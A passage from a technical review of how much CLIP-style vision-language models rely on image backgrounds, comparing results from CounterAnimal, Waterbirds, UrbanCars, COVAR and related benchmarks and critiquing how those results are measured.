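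They suggest that the selection overfitted mainly to the wording of the prompt, because using OpenAI's 80 prompts reduced the selecting model's drop by 6.7 points, to 23.46. But those prompts also reduced the drop for the other three ViT-B/32 models, by 3.4 to 5.5 points. The selecting model still had the largest drop of the four, so the selection seems to have fitted both the prompt and the model.

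The table below gives results by model. In the model names, B, L, H and bigG stand for increasing size, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 | 3.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.13% | 45.62% | 23.51 | 2.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.52 | 2.1 |
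| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 | 2.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 | 2.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B (filtered) | 90.77% | 80.55% | 10.22 | 2.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 | 2.1 |
| ViT-H/14, 384-pixel input | DFN-5B (filtered) | 90.23% | 83.67% | 6.56 | 1.8 |

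Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and carefully filtered training data reduce the drop, while more data alone does little. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop falls from 20.00 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.61 for ViT-bigG/14. Replacing LAION-2B with the filtered DataComp-1B cuts the drop for ViT-L/14 from 15.96 points to 9.39. LAION-2B has about five times as much data as LAION-400M, but training on it instead lowers the drop by only about one point for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. This fits the linear theory, in which adding data with the same correlation does not reduce the dependence on background.

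In one comparison in the appendix, however, the model trained on the larger dataset has the smaller drop. A ViT-B/16 trained on all of DataComp-1B drops 16.12 points, against 21.66 for one trained on a 140-million-pair subset. The model trained on the full set also saw many more examples during training, so the size of the dataset may not be the cause.

The drop in points also shrinks because better models make fewer mistakes in both groups. To allow for this, the last column of the table gives the odds of a correct label in the easy group divided by the odds in the hard group. A ratio of 1 would mean that the groups are equally hard. The ratio is only a rough guide, because each accuracy is an average over 45 classes. By this measure, model size helps less than the drop in points suggests. The ratio falls only from 2.4 for ViT-B/16 to 2.1 for ViT-bigG/14, both trained on LAION-2B. Filtering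 the data lowers the ratio for one ViT-L/14 but not the other.

Wang and colleagues used a different correction, which compares models' hard-group accuracy given their easy-group accuracy, and their conclusions about size and filtering held. Hard-group accuracy matters most to someone who wants to label photographs, and it rises from 36.95% to 83.67% across the table. It is less clear that the better models have a weaker preference for usual settings.

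### The comparison with ImageNet classifiers

On CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues found that CLIP was less robust than classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, the opposite of what earlier tests had suggested. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 lost 9.99 points between the easy and hard groups, while CLIP versions of the same network lost between 14.42 and 20.94. The ImageNet-trained ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, lost 7.65.

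This comparison favours the ImageNet classifiers, because CLIP's failures determined which photographs went into the test. The classifiers had also trained on labelled photographs of the 1,000 classes on the list of names. A CLIP model and an ImageNet classifier that are about equally accurate on the easy photographs differ only slightly on the hard ones. ConvNeXt-L, an ImageNet classifier, scores 89.12% on the easy group and 81.47% on the hard one, while the CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B scores 89.29% and 79.90%.

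In an appendix, the authors repeated the whole selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of the CLIP model. They called the result CounterAnimal-I. The drops, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Training | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 15.37 | 27.74 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 9.99 | 18.42 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 7.65 | 12.67 |
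| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, LAION-400M | 30.18 | 19.71 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, LAION-2B | 15.96 | 15.75 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, DataComp-1B | 9.39 | 11.82 |

On the new photographs, CLIP looks more robust. The DataComp model loses slightly less accuracy than ConvNeXt-L, and ResNet-50 loses almost as much as the CLIP model used to select the original photographs did on the original test. So CounterAnimal shows that CLIP's robustness on older tests came partly from how people chose the test images, which were hard for ImageNet classifiers, but it doesn't show that ImageNet classifiers are more robust in general.

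Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to different spurious cues in different training data. The results for ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-L support this, because neither model was used in the second selection and both lost far more accuracy than before. In the small sample of nine animals for which the paper lists both selections' backgrounds, the two kinds of training mostly lead to the same easy background but different hard ones. The easy background is the same for eight of the animals, and the hard one differs for seven. For the ostrich, both selections put ground in the easy group, but CLIP did worst with water and ResNet-50 with rock.

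### Removing the background from CounterAnimal

Rubinstein and colleagues tested how much of the gap between the easy and hard groups comes from background by removing the background. They used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each photograph, painted everything outside the chosen outline grey, cropped around the object and enlarged the result. With OpenAI's ViT-L/14, this reduced the gap from 15.0 points to 8.5, so by this measure background accounts for about 43% of it. They conclude that the hard photographs may be harder to classify for many other reasons.

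Rubinstein and colleagues chose the outline that gave the correct label the highest probability, so the method needed to know the answer. Wang and colleagues could object that this does not test how CLIP behaves when the answer is unknown, but that matters little here. When Rubinstein and colleagues instead chose the outline on which a group of CLIP models was least uncertain, without using the correct label, the gap was 8.8 points. They also checked the label-based choice on 100 pictures from Waterbirds, and it picked something other than the bird in only five.

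A stronger objection is that the unnatural grey backgrounds may hurt some groups more than others. With a weaker segmentation model, the gap fell only to 12.7 points, so imperfect outlines can also make background look less important than it is. If outlines are worse in the hard group, for example because a brown bird is hard to separate from branches, they could account for some of the remaining 8.5 points. On the other hand, cropping also makes every animal larger in the frame, and some of the improvement could come from the extra detail.

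The results for other CLIP models are harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' interpretation. After the background was greyed out, the gap stayed at about 10 points for the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B and about 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B. It remained above 5 points for all the models. Plausibly, the photographs differ in difficulty by roughly 5 to 10 points for reasons other than background, and models with larger gaps also depend on the background. The good ImageNet classifiers lose 8 to 10 points on CounterAnimal, which is consistent with this explanation but only suggestive, because they can use backgrounds too.

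The gap between the two groups also does not measure harm that background does to both. Rubinstein and colleagues tested AlphaCLIP, the CLIP variant that takes an object's outline as an extra input but still receives the background. The outline raised accuracy from 79.0% to 84.4% on the easy group and from 62.0% to 69.2% on the hard one, but hardly changed the gap. Some of the gain in accuracy comes from using the correct label to choose the outline, so it is an upper estimate of what a user could expect.

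### The regions behind the wrong labels

Agarwal and colleagues studied the same photographs, starting from the errors of a CLIP ViT-B/16. They found the regions that supported each wrong label with an attribution method that hides groups of patches and measures the change in the label's score. The model mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background reliance accounted for 6.23% in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, which they describe as nearly identical.

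The background figures must be percentages of the errors rather than of all photographs, though the wording leaves this unclear. The same breakdown gives 60.4% for look-alike classes on CounterAnimal, which is more than the share of photographs that the model got wrong in either group, so that figure can only be a percentage of the errors.

Background-driven errors affect about 2.0% of all photographs in the easy group (6.23% of the 32.1% that are misclassified) and 3.4% in the hard group (7.26% of 46.6%). The hard group's rate is about 70% higher, but the difference of 1.4 percentage points is only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in overall error rates. If this method identified every error that background causes, Wang and colleagues would have overstated background's contribution to the gap about tenfold.

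The method probably misses many of them, though, because it does not count errors like the jaguar on the grassland, where the background decides only a close choice. In Wang and colleagues' CounterAnimal results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the right name ranked first for 56.56% of the hard photographs and in the top five for 88.21%. So in nearly three quarters of the errors, the right name ranked between second and fifth out of a thousand. A small effect from the background could have decided many of these cases, although the rankings alone don't show that it did.

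Agarwal and colleagues' definition of background lowers the count further. They prompted a segmentation model to outline the named animal and any "foreground objects", so a distracting object such as a bucket would count as foreground. This report treats everything except the labelled object as background, so some errors that they assign to the foreground belong to the background here. An error caused by a hand holding a beetle could be one of these. The model's outlines seem accurate, as their overlap with existing hand-made outlines averaged 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 12,419 ImageNet images.

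GPT-4o identified look-alike errors from the two class names, without seeing the photograph. The result therefore shows that the two kinds of animal look similar, not that the similarity caused the error. About a third of the errors on CounterAnimal fall into neither category. In these, the supporting regions were mainly in the foreground, but the wrong class did not look like the right one. Agarwal and colleagues mention clutter and hidden parts of the object as possible reasons.

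Even with these reservations, their results make it unlikely that background accounts for all of the gap. They point out, for instance, that the flamingos in the easy and hard groups are in different poses, as expected when one group is standing in water and the other is against the sky. The grey-background test is better evidence of the size of the effect. It suggests that background causes a substantial share of the gap, though less than half, for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and little of it for the best models trained on filtered data.

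### A car in water and two similar birds

CounterAnimal contains only animals, many of them with close relatives among the 1,000 names, so look-alike errors are bound to be common. Background errors are easier to separate from these in NICO, a set of photographs of everyday animals and vehicles sorted by context. Agarwal and colleagues report that CLIP has a zero-shot accuracy of 88.36% on NICO and does badly on only a few combinations of object and context, such as a car in water, where accuracy is about 30%. In their example of a car that CLIP labels "ship", the image regions supporting the label are the water and the sky, whereas when CLIP correctly labels a car in water, they are on the car.

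A car looks little like a ship, so this is a clear but rare case of a scene-related label in an unedited photograph. The high overall accuracy suggests that an unusual background seldom changes the label when the object is easy to tell apart from the other candidates.

CounterAnimal remains in use, often with its original interpretation. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods that steer image representations, uses the easy photographs for training and validation and the hard ones for testing. It attributes CLIP's lower accuracy on the hard group to background. If greying out the background still leaves a gap of 8.5 points, a method that removed all dependence on background might leave a similar one, which its users may not expect.

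*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses the photographs in a test more directly relevant to look-alike errors. It pairs similar animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, and trains a classifier on pictures in which each animal appears on only one background. It then tests the classifier with the backgrounds swapped. Because the paired animals look alike, the background can determine which name the classifier chooses.

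The paper says that success on the swapped pictures strictly requires a representation of the animal itself, which may be too strong a claim for the ptarmigan. CounterAnimal shows ptarmigans on snow and on grass, and a ptarmigan looks more like a prairie chicken in its brown summer plumage than when it is white. A classifier that had learned from white birds on snow could therefore fail on brown ones even if it ignored the background.

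### Multimodal assistants on natural photographs

Many assistants that answer questions about pictures use a CLIP-type image encoder to supply visual information to a language model, which might correct for the background. Wang and colleagues tested two early assistants, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, on CounterAnimal. To save computing time, they limited each animal to 20 candidate names, chosen as the most confusing for the CLIP model used to build the dataset. They asked each assistant what the main object was and measured the probability it assigned to each name.

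| Model (20 candidate names) | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40.06% | 30.09% | 9.97 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-7B) | 47.99% | 39.73% | 8.26 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 86.38% | 72.12% | 14.26 |

The CLIP figures here come from the paper's appendix. The corresponding table in the main text mistakenly repeats the results for 1,000 names, but the two sets of figures differ by only a point or two.

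The assistants' accuracy was so low to begin with that their smaller drops do not show greater robustness. On the hard photographs, LLaVA kept 75% of its easy-group accuracy and MiniGPT-4 kept 83%, the same share as CLIP. When asked yes-or-no questions about each name instead, both assistants often reported animals that were not there.

A newer test works with yes-or-no questions and measures both kinds of mistake. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, asked assistants whether an object was in the picture, and compared photographs with and without something that usually accompanies it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. For photographs that do contain the object, their measure is

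$$\text{gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, cue}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, no cue})$$

The same subtraction for photographs without the object measures how much the background cue leads an assistant to report an object that is absent. This error is closer to CLIP's when it chooses a wrong label that fits the scene.

GPT-4 suggested up to 32 cues for each object, and an object detector ranked the photographs by how clearly each cue appeared. People who checked a sample of the detector's results agreed with them 93% of the time on COCO and 90% on ImageNet.

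In the earlier *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), Moayeri and colleagues ordered the photographs within each class by how strongly the usual cues appeared in them. Their method relied on features inside a neural network, and people had to judge which features were cues. Hosseini and colleagues note that it found no cues for nearly two thirds of ImageNet classes. Its advantage over CounterAnimal is that the ranking depends on what is in the picture, not on how often a model labels the picture correctly.

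With the strongest cue absent, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at recognising objects in COCO fell from 88.0% to 67.6%. Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported a hydrant seven times as often in streets without one as in random pictures without one. For GPT-4o-mini, cues raised the rate of such false reports 26-fold. (Ratios like these can be large even when the mistake is uncommon, if it almost never happens without the cue.)

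Hosseini and colleagues picked the cue with the largest gap for each object, which inflates the averages, just as choosing the best and worst backgrounds did in CounterAnimal. They compared the gaps with a random baseline and found that chance does not explain them. But photographs with and without a road can differ in other ways, such as the size of the hydrant, and this comparison does not control for those differences.

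In follow-up experiments, the image encoder showed the same kind of bias when tested without the language model. Asking the assistants to reason first helped only slightly, and even telling them about the misleading cue made no meaningful difference. At least part of the dependence on context therefore seems to be present before the language model starts to answer.

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in a wider range of systems. The 18 multimodal models and two open-vocabulary detectors tested performed significantly worse when objects appeared in unexpected surroundings and when expected objects were missing. The researchers used CLIP to pick the missing objects that best suited each scene, so the test may be especially hard for models whose encoders share CLIP's associations.

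We can't infer much about the strongest assistants of late 2026 from either set of results. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.2 are several generations old, and the newest model that Hosseini and colleagues tested, Qwen-3.5-9B, is small. They found significant gaps in that model too, but they warn against using their figures to rank models, because the strongest cue can differ between models.

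## The same object on a different background

A ptarmigan photographed on grass differs from one photographed on snow in both plumage and background, so natural photographs can't fully separate the two influences. Composite images, made by cutting an object out of its photograph and pasting it onto a different scene, separate them much better. The object looks the same as before, so if CLIP's label changes, the edit caused the change.

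Replacing the background can change more than the scenery. Cutting and pasting leaves unnatural edges, and a brown bird may be harder to see against branches than against the sea. Good tests therefore compare composites that have a fitting background with composites that have an unfitting one. Unnatural edges should then hurt both groups about equally, and most of the difference in accuracy comes from the scenery.

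### Four tests with artificial scenes

Waterbirds consists of birds cut from CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs sorted by species, and pasted onto scenes from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The test set has 5,794 pictures, with landbirds and waterbirds each split evenly between land and water backgrounds. Each bird appears only once, so the test compares two large sets of similar birds on different backgrounds rather than the same bird on both.

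UrbanCars adds a second cue, a companion object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each picture shows a car and a companion object in a city or country scene, and the model has to classify the car as "urban" or "country". Because the scene and the object vary separately, researchers can compare their effects.

ImageNet-9 has nine broad categories, such as dog and bird. Its "mixed random" version puts each object on a background from a picture of another category.

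ImageNet-D uses an image generator to blend objects from 113 ImageNet classes into scenes, and its background subset shows them in unlikely places, such as plates in a swimming pool. The images look more natural than pasted cut-outs, but the dataset has no matching set with the same plates on a table, so it measures accuracy in odd places and not how moving an object there changes accuracy.

Rubinstein and colleagues ran unmodified CLIP models on all four:

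| Test | Measure | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 83.6% | 72.9% |
| UrbanCars | Worst-group accuracy | 87.2% | 64.8% |
| ImageNet-9, mixed random | Accuracy | 91.9% | 81.1% |
| ImageNet-D, background subset | Accuracy | 17.6% | not reported |

(Their paper also gives 23.5% for CLIP on ImageNet-D in one place, but that is the score of AlphaCLIP in their more detailed results.)

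CLIP does well on ImageNet-9 even though every background comes from the wrong category. The dataset has only nine broad categories, so CLIP has few chances to confuse objects that look alike, and a randomly chosen background often won't strongly suggest any one wrong label. ImageNet-D is much harder, partly because its makers kept generated images that several existing models had mislabelled. Backgrounds still matter a lot there. Greying them out and enlarging the object raised CLIP's accuracy to 60.4%, even when the method did not use the correct label.

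### Birds on land and water

The table below breaks the Waterbirds results down by bird and background. The first two rows come from *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, which tested OpenAI's model and a much smaller-scale CLIP that its researchers trained on 12 million image-caption pairs. The other rows come from Peng and colleagues, who used models trained on LAION-2B. The last column averages the drop in accuracy for waterbirds moved to land and the drop for landbirds moved to water.

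| CLIP model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2022 test) | 88.3% | 70.1% | 99.1% | 90.5% | 13.4 |
| 12 million pairs (2022 test) | 80.2% | 48.1% | 71.7% | 38.8% | 32.5 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 94.4% | 59.0% | 88.5% | 34.6% | 44.6 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 86.0% | 50.9% | 95.6% | 63.8% | 33.4 |
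| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 92.5% | 71.0% | 95.3% | 52.5% | 32.1 |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 68.9% | 41.3% | 96.3% | 71.7% | 26.1 |

In every row, both kinds of bird are harder to classify on the wrong background. The groups are large enough that differences of this size can't be chance.

Worst-group accuracy, the usual summary, gives a misleading picture of the four LAION-2B models. It rises from 34.6% for the smallest to 52.5% for ViT-L/14 and then falls to 41.3% for ViT-H/14, as if the largest model depended more on background. But the average drop shrinks with every increase in size. ViT-H/14 has a low worst group because it is reluctant to answer "waterbird" at all, and misses almost a third of waterbirds even on water. (That reluctance also lowers its accuracy on matching backgrounds, so it has less to lose.)

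A model's general preference for one of the two names therefore affects its worst-group accuracy as much as the background does. The worst group is landbirds on water for ViT-L/14 and waterbirds on land for ViT-H/14. If adding a constant to one name's score removed the preference and traded errors between the two mismatched groups one for one, both groups would have an accuracy of about 62% for ViT-L/14 and 56% for ViT-H/14. For OpenAI's model in the 2022 test, both would be at about 80%, ten points above its reported worst-group accuracy.

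### Cars in the city and the country

Peng and colleagues report accuracy on three sets of UrbanCars pictures: those with the usual scene and companion object, those with the opposite scene, and those with the opposite companion object.

| CLIP model (LAION-2B) | Usual combination | Scene changed | Companion changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 79.6% | 36.4% | 75.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.0% | 37.2% | 70.0% |
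| ViT-L/14 | 80.4% | 32.8% | 73.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 84.0% | 34.4% | 68.4% |

Changing the scene lowers accuracy by 43 to 50 points, while changing the companion object lowers it by 4 to 16, perhaps because a hydrant or a cow takes up much less of the picture. With the scene changed, every model falls below the 50% expected from guessing, so the scene usually influences the label more than the car does, and using a larger model doesn't help.

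These answers may not be errors in the ordinary sense. Peng and colleagues appear to have used the two category names in their prompts, and "urban" and "country" describe places, so "country car" is a reasonable label for a city car on a farm track. The intended answer depends on how UrbanCars divides car models into two groups, which isn't described in the prompt.

Rubinstein and colleagues used the names of the individual car models instead, and counted an answer as correct if the highest-scoring name belonged to the right group of models. Their ViT-L/14 was right 87.2% of the time on its worst group of pictures, compared with 32.8% for Peng and colleagues' when the scene changed. The two papers divide the pictures differently, but that can't explain the gap, because accuracy on the worst group can't be higher than the average across the groups.

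### Why the baselines disagree

The same problem affects Waterbirds. Published worst-group accuracies for an unmodified CLIP ViT-L/14 range from 10.4% to 83.6%. The two lowest figures appear in *Clarify* (2024), which took them from an earlier paper by Adila and colleagues.

| Where reported | Names in the prompts | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clarify*, group prompts | Type of bird and background | 70.7% | 10.4% |
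| *Clarify*, class prompts | Type of bird | 88.7% | 27.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Apparently type of bird, in 80 templates | 75.7% | 52.5% |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | Bird species | not reported | 83.6% |

Peng and colleagues used a version of ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, while Rubinstein and colleagues used OpenAI's. Training can matter a lot, as the two models in the 2022 test show. But these two versions had almost the same drop on CounterAnimal, so the weights alone probably don't explain a 31-point difference on Waterbirds.

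The class names are a more likely explanation. "Waterbird" contains the word "water" and "landbird" contains "land", so the background can match the prompt directly, as it probably did for the water snake in CounterAnimal. Rubinstein and colleagues instead compared each picture with the names of all the species in CUB, then looked up whether the best match was a waterbird or a landbird. The background affects the score of a prompt like "a photo of a Laysan Albatross" less directly. Confusing similar species also matters less with this method, since mistaking one gull for another still gives the right answer.

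The *Perceptual Grouping* paper also used species names. Its researchers averaged the text embeddings for each type of bird, added a third category called "background", and compared all three with each location in the image separately. They ignored the locations that best matched "background" and used the rest to choose between the two types of bird. They warn that accuracy and apparent robustness both vary substantially with the choice of prompts. Their 70.1% for OpenAI's model is therefore not directly comparable with either of the later ViT-L/14 figures.

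The wording of the prompts can even change which group has the lowest accuracy. In Peng and colleagues' test, ViT-L/14 does worst on landbirds on water, which their reported averages imply make up about 39% of the test set. With *Clarify*'s class prompts, the worst group's accuracy is 27.3%. If that group were landbirds on water, average accuracy on the same test set could be no higher than 72%, but *Clarify* reports 88.7%. So unless that average weights the groups differently, its worst group must be one of the waterbird groups, and its model favored the landbird label, unlike the model in Peng and colleagues' test.

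In *Clarify*'s figures, naming the background in the prompts lowered CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 27.3% to 10.4%, and that of ALIGN, another model of the same type, from 50.3% to 5.8%. One might expect such prompts to help, since a water background matches "a landbird on water" and "a waterbird on water" equally. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) instead averaged each type of bird's text embeddings over several backgrounds. Specific words such as "ocean" raised the worst-group accuracy, general ones such as "water" helped less, and poorly chosen keywords lowered it.

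Researchers haven't settled on standard wording for prompts. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses prompts written by GPT-4, in which landbirds appear "in forest", "in mountain" or "in terrain" and waterbirds "in ocean" or "in river".

Nobody seems to have varied the weights, names and scoring method one at a time, so how much each contributes to the disagreement is unknown. A method that raises worst-group accuracy from 27% to 60% may have done so more by correcting a poor prompt than by reducing dependence on background. Comparisons between methods are informative only when the methods start from the same baseline.

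### Noise in place of the background

Researchers can also leave the object in its original photograph and corrupt only its surroundings. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. They took a classifier trained to resist small malicious changes to images and found the five internal features that contributed most to each class. For each feature, five online workers viewed pictures with the relevant regions highlighted and judged whether those regions showed the object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 630 of the 5,000 features were spurious, meaning that they corresponded to a separate object or the background, and 357 classes had at least one such feature.

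The researchers then added random noise to the highlighted regions. For one spurious background feature of the loggerhead, a sea turtle, they used the 65 photographs in which the feature was strongest. CLIP ViT-B/32 recognised 84.6% of them before the noise and 30.8% afterwards, a drop of 53.8 points. The drop varied widely between classes. Accuracy fell from 87.7% to 12.3% for mountain tents, but only from 72.3% to 69.2% for police vans. The problem is not specific to CLIP, as an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost 73.8 points on the same loggerhead photographs.

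These drops probably overstate the role of background, because the highlighted regions are imprecise. Singla and colleagues show an example in which a region meant to mark the background also covers much of the object. For their overall comparison they therefore used a stricter method. They marked the parts of the picture that belong to the object, widened these regions, and added noise either everywhere outside them or only inside them. The averages over 985 classes were:

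| Model | No noise | Noise outside the object | Noise on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet labels | 87.6% | 82.6% | 74.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% |

Corrupting the surroundings costs CLIP ViT-B/32 7.7 points on average, far less than in the loggerhead example and less than half as much as corrupting the object. To compare models that tolerate noise to different degrees, Singla and colleagues calculate a *relative core sensitivity*:

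$$\text{RCS} = \frac{A_{\text{object}} - A_{\text{background}}}{2\min(\bar{a},\,1-\bar{a})}$$

Here $A_{\text{object}}$ is the accuracy when only the object is free of noise, $A_{\text{background}}$ is the accuracy when only the background is free of noise, and $\bar{a}$ is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible for a model with that average. CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 0.12, the lowest of the 42 models tested. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 scores 0.18 and ResNet-50 scores 0.46. By this measure, CLIP's vision transformers rely less on the object, relative to its surroundings, than the other models do, though part of the difference comes from the architecture.

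Noise is a crude way to remove background information because it also adds a strange texture. One of the ImageNet classifiers became four points more accurate when the background was noisy. The test also measures something different from Waterbirds. Most of these objects are in their usual surroundings, so a drop in accuracy shows that the background had been helping CLIP find the right label, but not how often an unusual background leads to a wrong one.

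### Pictures with no object

CLIP still labels a photograph of an empty lake, because the softmax divides all the probability among the listed names, which don't usually include "none of these". Peng and colleagues give examples of background-only pictures that score highly for object names, but these examples don't show how often such pictures score highly.

In an indirect test, Rubinstein and colleagues cut ImageNet photographs into segments and checked whether a model's confidence could be used to distinguish segments that showed the labelled object from those that did not. With every measure of confidence they tried, a randomly chosen object segment ranked above a randomly chosen background segment more than 80% of the time. So CLIP is usually less confident when the object is missing, but there are many exceptions.

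Those exceptions matter on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 78.6% when the researchers kept only the segment that CLIP labeled most confidently, five points lower than with the whole picture. With accurate outlines of the birds, it was 96.7%. In a fair number of pictures, CLIP must have given its most confident label to something other than the whole bird, possibly a piece of the scenery.

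### How far composites generalise

Pasted objects look unnatural. A duck may float above the ground or be lit from the wrong side, and CLIP's training data contained few such pictures. This could lower accuracy in all four Waterbirds groups, but it is less likely to explain the difference between them, unless the cut-outs keep traces of their original surroundings, such as a rim of blue around a gull.

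Having only two classes probably exaggerates the effect. Any boost that water gives "waterbird" counts against the only alternative, "landbird", a rare word that may match even a clear picture of a sparrow only weakly. On NICO, where the 19 names are everyday words such as "dog" and "car", even the smallest model that Peng and colleagues tested averaged more than 93% accuracy for every class across that class's real settings. But a longer list can also make the effect worse by including more wrong names that suit the scene.

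Finally, the test sets contain far more misleading backgrounds than most photo collections. Half the birds in the Waterbirds test set are on the wrong background, compared with under 5% in the training set, which its makers intended to be more realistic. If 95% of the test backgrounds matched, Peng and colleagues' figures imply that ViT-L/14's average accuracy would be about 93% instead of 76%, only two points lower than if every background matched. But for pictures from a camera beside a garden pond, where most of the landbirds appear next to water, accuracy on those birds could be closer to 52.5%.

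## Small, partly hidden and crowded objects

The animals in CounterAnimal are large and in plain view. Background should matter more when an object is small or partly hidden, because the object then adds less to the score for its own label.

CLIP can fail on small, partly hidden or crowded objects for several reasons. A distant canoe may cover too few pixels to identify, even against a blank background (lost detail). A motorboat beside it may dominate the embedding, so that CLIP names the motorboat instead (competition). Or the water may lead CLIP to answer "dock" although there is no dock (scene pull). Accuracy alone doesn't show which of these caused an error.

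### How COVAR varies background and size

Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset called COVAR to vary the background while keeping the object the same. They took 50 ImageNet photographs of each of 33 classes, ranging from African elephants and slugs to submarines and stoves. They then used an image editor, Emu2, to put each object into 20 new settings, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track, instructing it not to change the object. This produced 33,000 pictures.

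COVAR includes 11 more versions of each picture: four with a smaller object, two from new viewpoints, two flips, and one each with a shift, a crop and a rotation. The total is 396,000 images. An image generator made the object smaller by extending the scene outwards, up to a factor of eight, with the object kept in the centre. A smaller object therefore always comes with more scenery.

### Accuracy on new backgrounds

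When choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet names, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 percentage points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. The drop was close to zero for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. The water ouzel's drop is expected, because CLIP sometimes recognises the bird by the water around it. The drop for a class also depends on the model, and for barn spiders it was about 20 points with ViT-B/16 and about 80 with ViT-B/32.

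Agarwal and colleagues also list the labels that CLIP chose most often in each setting. These included "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car" for railway tracks, "Arabian camel" for deserts, and "vulture" and "airship" for the sky. Many of these answers may be correct, because camels, vultures and airships are among the 33 classes, and some of the desert pictures do show a camel. Only "bullet train" and "freight car" are certain to be wrong. Every setting contains the same objects, so the differences between the lists must come from the settings, but they reflect both the help that a fitting scene gives and the harm that a misleading one does.

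These results also depend on Emu2 not having changed the objects. Agarwal and colleagues had 41 people rate how well the edits preserved the main object, and the average was 4.86 out of 5, so large changes are unlikely. But most people wouldn't notice a small change that makes an alligator lizard look more like some other lizard, and CLIP had to choose between several kinds of lizard. A useful control would be to have Emu2 redraw each object's usual background, which would show how much editing alone lowers CLIP's accuracy. The results for warplanes and chimpanzees suggest that this effect can be small.

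Most of the new errors were not background-driven, even though only the background was meant to change. ViT-B/16 mislabelled 47.8% of the pictures with new backgrounds, and 15.6% of those errors were background-driven, which is about 7.5% of all the pictures. Even if none of these errors occurred with the original backgrounds, they would explain less than a third of the 23.78-point drop.

Damage by the editor may explain some of the rest. But a new background can also cause errors by removing support for the right label. Suppose CLIP labels a water ouzel in a living room as some other dark bird because the background was changed. The attribution method would not count this error as background-driven, since the regions that support the wrong label are on the bird. This is another reason to think that the method's counts are too low.

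### Shrinking the object

The next table shows results for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B. It converts the shares of errors that Agarwal and colleagues report into shares of all pictures.

| | New background only | Object also smaller | Viewpoint also changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62.2% | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| Background-driven error | 5.9% | 20.4% | 11.9% |
| Fine-grained confusion | 19.6% | 21.0% | 25.1% |
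| Other error | 12.3% | 26.0% | 32.7% |

Shrinking the object and changing the viewpoint reduce accuracy by about the same amount. Background-driven errors rise from 15.7% of all errors to 30.2% when the object is smaller, but only to 17.1% when the viewpoint changes. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that small objects make CLIP rely more on background and that odd viewpoints mostly don't. The contrast is less sharp in absolute terms, since the number of background-driven errors more than triples with smaller objects and doubles with new viewpoints. An unfamiliar viewpoint therefore seems to increase the background's influence somewhat too.

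In one example, the scene leads CLIP to the wrong label. CLIP recognises an African elephant on a railway track, but answers "freight car" when the elephant is smaller and there is more track.

Part of the rise may come from the counting method, though. When the object covers only a few patches, even a region that the attribution method picked by chance would almost always lie mainly in the background. About half of the additional errors count as background-driven. Most of the others are neither background-driven nor confusions between look-alikes, and some of these presumably involve objects too small to identify.

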